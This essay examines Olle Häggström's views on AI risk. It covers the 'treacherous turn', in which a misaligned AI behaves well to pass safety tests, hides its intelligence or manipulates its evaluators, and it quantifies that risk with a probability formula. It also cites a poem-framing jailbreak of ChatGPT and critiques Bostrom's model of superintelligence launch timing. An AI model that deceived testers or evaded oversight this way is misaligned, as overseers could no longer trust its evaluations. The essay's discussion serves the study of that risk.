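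This is a problem for anyone who wants to test whether an AI is safe. Let p be the probability, before any tests, that an AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with ours. Let q be the probability that a misaligned AI recognizes the tests and behaves well in order to pass them. Assume that an aligned AI always passes, and that a misaligned AI that doesn't pretend will fail sooner or later. Then, even after an endless series of passed tests, the probability that the AI is misaligned is

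pq / (pq + 1 − p)

If p is one half and q is one tenth, this comes to 1/11, or about 9 percent, and more testing of the same kind will not lower it. If q is 1, the probability stays at one half and we have learned nothing from the tests. To get the probability close to zero, we need some other reason to believe that q is close to zero.

Häggström does not mention the treacherous turn in his 2014 review. He says only that Bostrom sketches how an AI might outwit people who rely on always being able to pull the plug. In the comments, a reader suggested that people could deceive the paperclip machine by making its sensors register wire going in and paperclips coming out. Häggström replied that this was suspiciously similar to the naive argument about pulling the plug. In the treacherous turn, by contrast, the AI deceives people by controlling what they see.

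Häggström used the idea most clearly ten years later, in *On Anthropic's call for proposals for third-party model evaluations* (2024). He recalls there that he had not been fully prepared to take it in when he read the book. He had expected or hoped that alignment researchers would soon find an easy way around it and reduce it to "a noteworthy technicality", but they had not. He now thought it was central to the basic problem with safety evaluations, which is that nobody knows how to show that an AI lacks dangerous capabilities without first assuming that it is not superhumanly good at deception and manipulation. The argument for the AI's safety is then partly circular. In the formula above, the testers would be assuming a low q to conclude that the AI is safe.

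Anthropic's announcement asking outsiders to develop better evaluations gave some support to his argument. The company wrote that its research showed that models can, under some circumstances, learn dangerous goals, keep them through safety training and deceive users about what they are doing. Häggström welcomed the call for help, but suggested that it might be even better not to build models that existing methods can't show to be safe. He said the same of OpenAI and Anthropic's other competitors.

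A footnote to the post unintentionally shows how hard such testing is. Häggström playfully asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name the ten greatest AI researchers of all time. Claude put Turing first and listed nobody from Anthropic. Häggström then told it that he had been checking whether the company had programmed it to favor its own people, and that it had passed with dignity. But a model with such a bias could have given the same list if it had guessed the purpose of the question. A reader then asked Claude whether it really wanted anything other than to help people, and it gave the expected answer that it had no personal desires, which is weak evidence for the same reason.

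Another reader doubted that an AI has any fundamental drives, and thought its makers should know what they were if it did. Häggström wished this were true but said everything suggested otherwise, because deep learning networks are black boxes. If the makers did know, he said, the alignment problem would already be largely solved. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to avoid the treacherous turn through better behavioral tests, because testers only need to infer an AI's goals from its behavior when they can't read them directly.

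### From decades to years

In his review, Häggström could not say whether 2030 or 2200 was the more realistic date for the breakthrough, so the treacherous turn could seem a remote worry. His book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) covers many technologies that might transform society, and he had not yet decided which would matter most. The philosopher Lars Bergström, who reviewed the book in 2016, took its main message to be that we need much more research of the kind done by Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Yudkowsky's in Berkeley. In the introduction to his English newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, Häggström writes that he then believed the great AI transition was most likely at least decades away. From about 2019, he began to expect it sooner. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI, and realized he had to take seriously the possibility that it was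 only years away.

His books show the change as well. In the 2021 edition of *Tänkande maskiner*, he thought that human-level AI might take a century or more, or only a few decades, but that it would be unwise to dismiss OpenAI's employees, whose median guess in a 2020 poll was 15 years. In the 2023 afterword, he was still very uncertain but placed most of the probability considerably earlier. He thought the decisive turning point might well come before 2030, though he still considered the 2030s, the 2040s or even later perfectly reasonable. He gave weight to a revised forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had moved her median date from 2050 to 2040 for AI with an impact at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. He also cited a report by Tom Davidson on how AI tools that speed up AI research could dramatically accelerate progress.

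He had also changed his mind about what to watch for. In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021), Häggström disputes the common argument that AI is far from dangerous because it still makes ridiculous mistakes, such as when an automatic camera meant to follow the ball in a soccer match followed a linesman's bald head instead. He replies that "common sense" is mostly a label for whatever humans still do better, so there will be failures to point to until AI matches us at everything. AI may be able to take power before then, because it needs only the abilities that matter for doing so. He guesses that these include building better AI and using language. As a small example, he mentions a program that reached a superhuman level at Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a maze, apparently without learning that a box in a corner is stuck forever.

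The post's argument implies that a treacherous turn would be harder to see coming, though the post does not mention the idea. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI strikes when it is strong enough to succeed. If Häggström is right, an AI might reach that point while it still makes mistakes that people laugh at, and those mistakes would reassure them.

### Alignment in 2025 and 2026

Häggström's doubts about alignment also came from watching how companies train their models. In the 2023 afterword, he describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more answers people like. He says this does not work, "or at least not fully". For example, in late 2022 ChatGPT refused to explain how to hotwire a car, but did so once the user insisted that it only had to deliver a poem. He thought the harm from such failures was still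 tolerable, and worried more about what they implied for stronger AI. Another problem is that this training rewards answers people approve of, which a treacherous AI would also give.

In his talk in Lund in May 2025, Häggström said that nobody had a convincing plan for solving alignment, while AI was getting better at a furious pace. He cited a finding by the research organization METR that AI had gone from handling software tasks that take a human expert seconds in 2019 to ones that take about an hour, with the length doubling every seven months on average. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about 35 hours. He also praised *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four coauthors in which AI becomes as good as the best human AI developers in 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. It has two endings, one in which humanity is gone by 2030 and one in which things go much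 better.

Häggström's answer was an emergency brake on the most powerful systems, to give alignment research a chance to catch up. He was still concerned, as in 2014, with how fast control research was moving relative to AI development. Back then he hoped to improve that ratio by speeding up control research, but by 2025 he wanted to slow down AI.

A better ratio may still not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Häggström (2024) draws on a graphic by Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that ranks how difficult it might be, from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo project, to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, and finally to impossible. Olah argues that we should spread our belief across the whole scale and work hard to reduce the uncertainty. If alignment is near the easy end, alignment research could succeed in time even if it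 is far behind. At the other end, C in the inequality is so large that no realistic slowdown would be enough, and only a halt would help.

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026), Häggström describes three ways we might avoid catastrophe. Technical obstacles might stop AI before it can overpower us, alignment might turn out to be much easier than expected, or people might halt the race. He thinks there is a real risk that humanity will be wiped out by the early 2030s or sooner, but insists that he is not predicting it. He gives the possibility that alignment is much easier than expected somewhat more credence than Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares do, mainly because everyone may be confused about such a difficult question, but he isn't willing to bet humanity's future on that possibility.

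In his 2026 essay on the reckless race, Häggström repeats that an AI can know what people value without sharing those values, and says AI already has some of this knowledge. The knowledge can make matters worse, because an AI that knows what people approve of is better equipped to pass their tests.

He returned to the danger of hidden intentions in *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 essay aimed mainly at recent papers by Bostrom and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had said in a podcast that if we had AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", everyone in Washington would know it. Häggström objects in a note that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough that it might hide its misalignment or its vast intelligence. He adds that growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, suggests that today's systems are beginning to develop such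 situational awareness.

Besides situational awareness, treachery requires a goal that conflicts with the makers' goals and a plan to hide it until the AI is strong enough to act on it. Even a loyal model might notice that a test scenario looks artificial. But once a model can recognize tests, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere. To learn more, researchers would have to compare its behavior when it suspects a test with its behavior when it doesn't.

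## Does he accept Bostrom's arguments as a guide to policy?

Häggström takes Bostrom's warnings about AI more seriously now than he did in 2014, but he is wary of letting Bostrom's calculations determine government policy. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. On page 242 of *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström said he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought that politicians might come to see this as "a guide to policy worth taking literally".

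### Ten quadrillion future lives

Bostrom's claim comes from a short calculation. On conservative assumptions, he estimates that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-6 times 10^-2, or 10^-8, so the expected number of lives saved is

10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8

That is 100 million, or a hundred times a million.

Häggström found it hard to fault this reasoning and was inclined to accept it in the abstract, but he worried about what a leader might do with it. In his example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. One millionth of 10^16 is 10 billion expected lives, more than a hundred times the population of Germany, so a president who trusts the arithmetic may decide to kill everyone in the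 country with nuclear weapons. If the president counted only the 7 billion or so people then alive, the expected loss would be about 7,000 lives, too few to justify the attack by the same arithmetic.

Häggström points out that destroying Germany would probably raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million, but he isn't sure that world leaders would understand this. In the end he rejects the attack because there are "things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake. This is the better answer, because it doesn't depend on the side effects of one example. But it leaves open how much people should give up by peaceful means. Bergström (2016), in *Recensioner*, notes that Häggström wavers on whether humanity should spend nearly everything it has on preventing extinction. Häggström seems to think it should, but then resists because people alive now would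 have to sacrifice too much.

The huge numbers made him uneasy here, although two years earlier, in the dispute over the Milky Way preserve, he had used huge absolute numbers against Bostrom's reasoning in fractions. But he did not give up on future generations. Häggström has complained that the philosopher Émile Torres repeatedly cites his work in a way that makes him look like an opponent of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Häggström (2025) writes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that longtermism has "a lot going for it", but that he has come to consider it "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill everyone by 2030.

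### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom also considers what governments might have to do about dangerous technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

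Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

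Bostrom's general remedies are much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Full protection against a weapon that anyone could make at home would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, perhaps before the weapon existed. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also says that other considerations must be taken into account before anyone draws firm conclusions for policy.

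A search turned up no statement by Häggström for or against the hypothesis. In *Here Be Dragons* he starts from a similar concern, that some scientific progress is dangerous. He calls it irresponsible to send messages to possible civilizations in space, since we can't assume they are peaceful. But according to Bergström, Häggström mainly asks for more research on such risks. That doesn't imply he would accept worldwide surveillance. In his 2025 paper, Häggström calls for fierce regulation of AI companies and binding international agreements, which would strengthen global governance in one area only.

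### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) alarmed Häggström much more. Bostrom considers when humanity should launch superintelligence and finds that even a high risk of extinction is often worth taking. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, whereas critics had compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure their diseases and reverse aging.

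This time he adopts what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist and so leaves out the 10^16 future lives. An impersonal perspective would also count future people who may or may not come to exist, but he leaves that for later work.

His basic model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

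(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost, because people go on dying. Let m0 be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk falls. It follows from Bostrom's formula for the best date that people should wait until the risk has come down to

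(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and launch immediately if it is already lower. The starting risk affects only how long this takes. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch point is 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the wait is about nine years. If research removes only 1 percent a year, the launch point is 69 percent, so at a risk of 50 percent the best choice is to launch today. Slow progress favors haste because waiting achieves so little. With no progress at all, the limit of 97 percent applies again, and the model favors launching at once if the risk is 95 percent and never launching if it is 99.

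In later versions Bostrom gives less weight to distant years and to each additional year of an already long life, and both changes usually lengthen the wait. He also lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects it to jump once researchers have a real AGI to study, so the best time for a pause is after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause typically lasts months or a few years.

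This advice depends on how much researchers can learn from the finished system. In Bostrom's model of testing, the chance that a system fails a test equals its remaining risk, so the most dangerous systems fail most often. An AI planning a treacherous turn would instead pass the tests despite being dangerous. Häggström argued in 2025, about the AI companies' testing, that testers have to run a model to test it, and a model very good at manipulation might manipulate them first. He did not repeat this point against Bostrom, but it's a strong objection to relying on a short pause at the end.

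### Häggström's objections

Häggström considers Bostrom one of the greatest influences on his own view of AI, and Bostrom's paper came as "a bit of a shock". In *Full speed ahead!* he complains that the paper leaves out future generations, whose well-being was central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom is open about this, but Häggström calls the passage explaining it "a kind of deniability clause", because if people object that the conclusion is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out where one perspective leads. Häggström insists that Bostrom is responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone to a future that may never come.

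Bostrom answered similar criticism when he discussed the paper with readers online. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting perspective is correct. He sees it as one possible voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share influence, and thinks it is worth finding out what each view implies. He also asked whether some of his earlier papers, which focused mostly on the impersonal perspective, deserved the same condemnation.

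That is a reasonable defense of the method, and the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, states the restriction. But Bostrom told readers that he had set aside a planned impersonal analysis to keep the paper from growing even longer, and that he might never write it. He also opens his abstract with the comparison to surgery, before he mentions any restriction, so anyone who remembers only that sentence will take it as his verdict on whether to build superintelligence.

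The restriction also greatly affects the results. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example above, where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this lengthens the wait from about nine years to nearly twenty and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

The objection is slightly at odds with Häggström's own practice, since he had called future lives a detour only months before. He wrote elsewhere that as he came to expect superintelligence sooner, he began to worry mainly about whether he, his loved ones and the rest of the eight billion people alive today would live into the 2030s and 2040s. Bostrom's paper is about those same eight billion people. If superintelligence might give them 1,400 years each, Häggström can't object only that it might also kill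 them. He has to appeal to future generations again or argue that people alive today don't want to take the gamble.

Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people live, and pays little attention to what else they want. Bostrom does consider that people care about each other. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström answers that this covers only people alive today, and that he also cares about future generations.

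Bostrom concedes in a note that people may have such preferences, and he agreed with a reader that many don't want the world to end. He thought this belonged in a separate analysis. But a living person's wish for humanity to continue is an interest of someone who already exists, so a person-affecting analysis can't leave it out just because it's about the future.

The strength of such wishes is harder to judge. Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would refuse even 1 percent and find the idea absurd. A reader replied that they would personally accept 1 percent and seriously consider 20 percent, and Häggström admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. Bostrom is right that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations, but a government can care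 much less about future people than about living ones and still consider extinction a catastrophe.

### Consent

Häggström's remaining complaint is that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent", an omission he finds shockingly elitist. In 2025 he had illustrated why consent matters with an imagined taxi driver who at least asks his passengers whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, and Häggström doubted that Altman had asked more than a very few of the eight billion people he might be putting at risk.

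In medicine, a patient can refuse treatment. If everyone could refuse a technology that affects the whole world, any one person could stop it, and technological progress would halt. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, because people can no longer opt out. Häggström therefore concludes that the medical idea does not fit decisions of this size and asks for democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He also says there that his earlier paper insisted on informed consent, which is a stronger requirement than the one that paper actually reached.

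Bostrom's analogy makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. But a majority vote would not give every patient a choice. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. A majority that voted to wait would be deciding for them too. The case for asking first is still strong, because people can vote again after waiting but not after a failed launch.

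Another reader noticed a problem in one of Bostrom's footnotes, which lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. In the basic model, a 90 percent risk that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 90 percent of people. Launching comes out ahead in both cases, because a tenth of 1,400 years is 140 years, well above 40. Most people would call the second case mass murder. Like the attack on Germany, it shows why Häggström doesn't want politicians to take such calculations literally, and here the problem arises even though the calculation leaves out future people.

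### Is it accelerationism?

Häggström describes the paper as an argument for "AI accelerationism", which fits about half of Bostrom's advice. Bostrom wants to reach AGI quickly. When he lets the decision-maker choose the pace of development as well as the length of the pause, the best launch date is often earlier than it otherwise would be. He also lists 14 ways a pause could backfire, including AI work shifting to the military and a temporary halt becoming a permanent ban. But he recommends slowing down before deployment, which Häggström never mentions. He also states that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

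Bostrom's advice is to hurry to AGI and then pause, and the first part is much easier to follow. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead over its competitors, but he admits that any such lead would be only a few months. A company could hurry to AGI on his advice and then find that its lead is too small to let it stop. Häggström fears that Amodei, whom he considers clever enough to see the flaws in the paper, will read it as encouragement to press on.

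### Why he will not calculate the risk

Bostrom's model needs a probability of catastrophe as an input, and Häggström won't calculate one. The reader who was willing to accept a 1 percent risk asked how Häggström arrived at his double-digit estimates. Häggström replied that nobody can calculate the risk exactly, but that the situation as a whole points strongly toward extinction if we build superintelligence soon. The reader still wanted a rough calculation that others could check and update, since intuitions about probability are often wrong.

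Häggström agreed that a good calculation would be useful and said he could easily improvise a calculation. But he thought calculations in scientific arguments either provide insight that would be hard to get without them or are decoration that makes the argument look more precise than it is. He thought a world with superintelligence was too unfamiliar for a model to provide such insight, and he considered a decorative calculation contrary to his professional ethics. He also warned the reader not to conclude that the risk must be low.

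He is similarly reluctant to say what risk he would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would tolerate from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström says only that his is far below the current risk. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

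Häggström's caution is honest, but it leaves him without an argument he could use against Bostrom. A "double-digit" risk could be anything from 10 to 99 percent, and across that range the best launch date in Bostrom's model can fall anywhere from today to decades from now. If the risk starts at 95 percent and research removes 5 percent of what remains each year, the best launch date is about 21 years away, even when only existing people count. Someone as worried as Häggström could use the model to argue for a long delay, but would first have to put numbers on both the risk and the speed of safety research.
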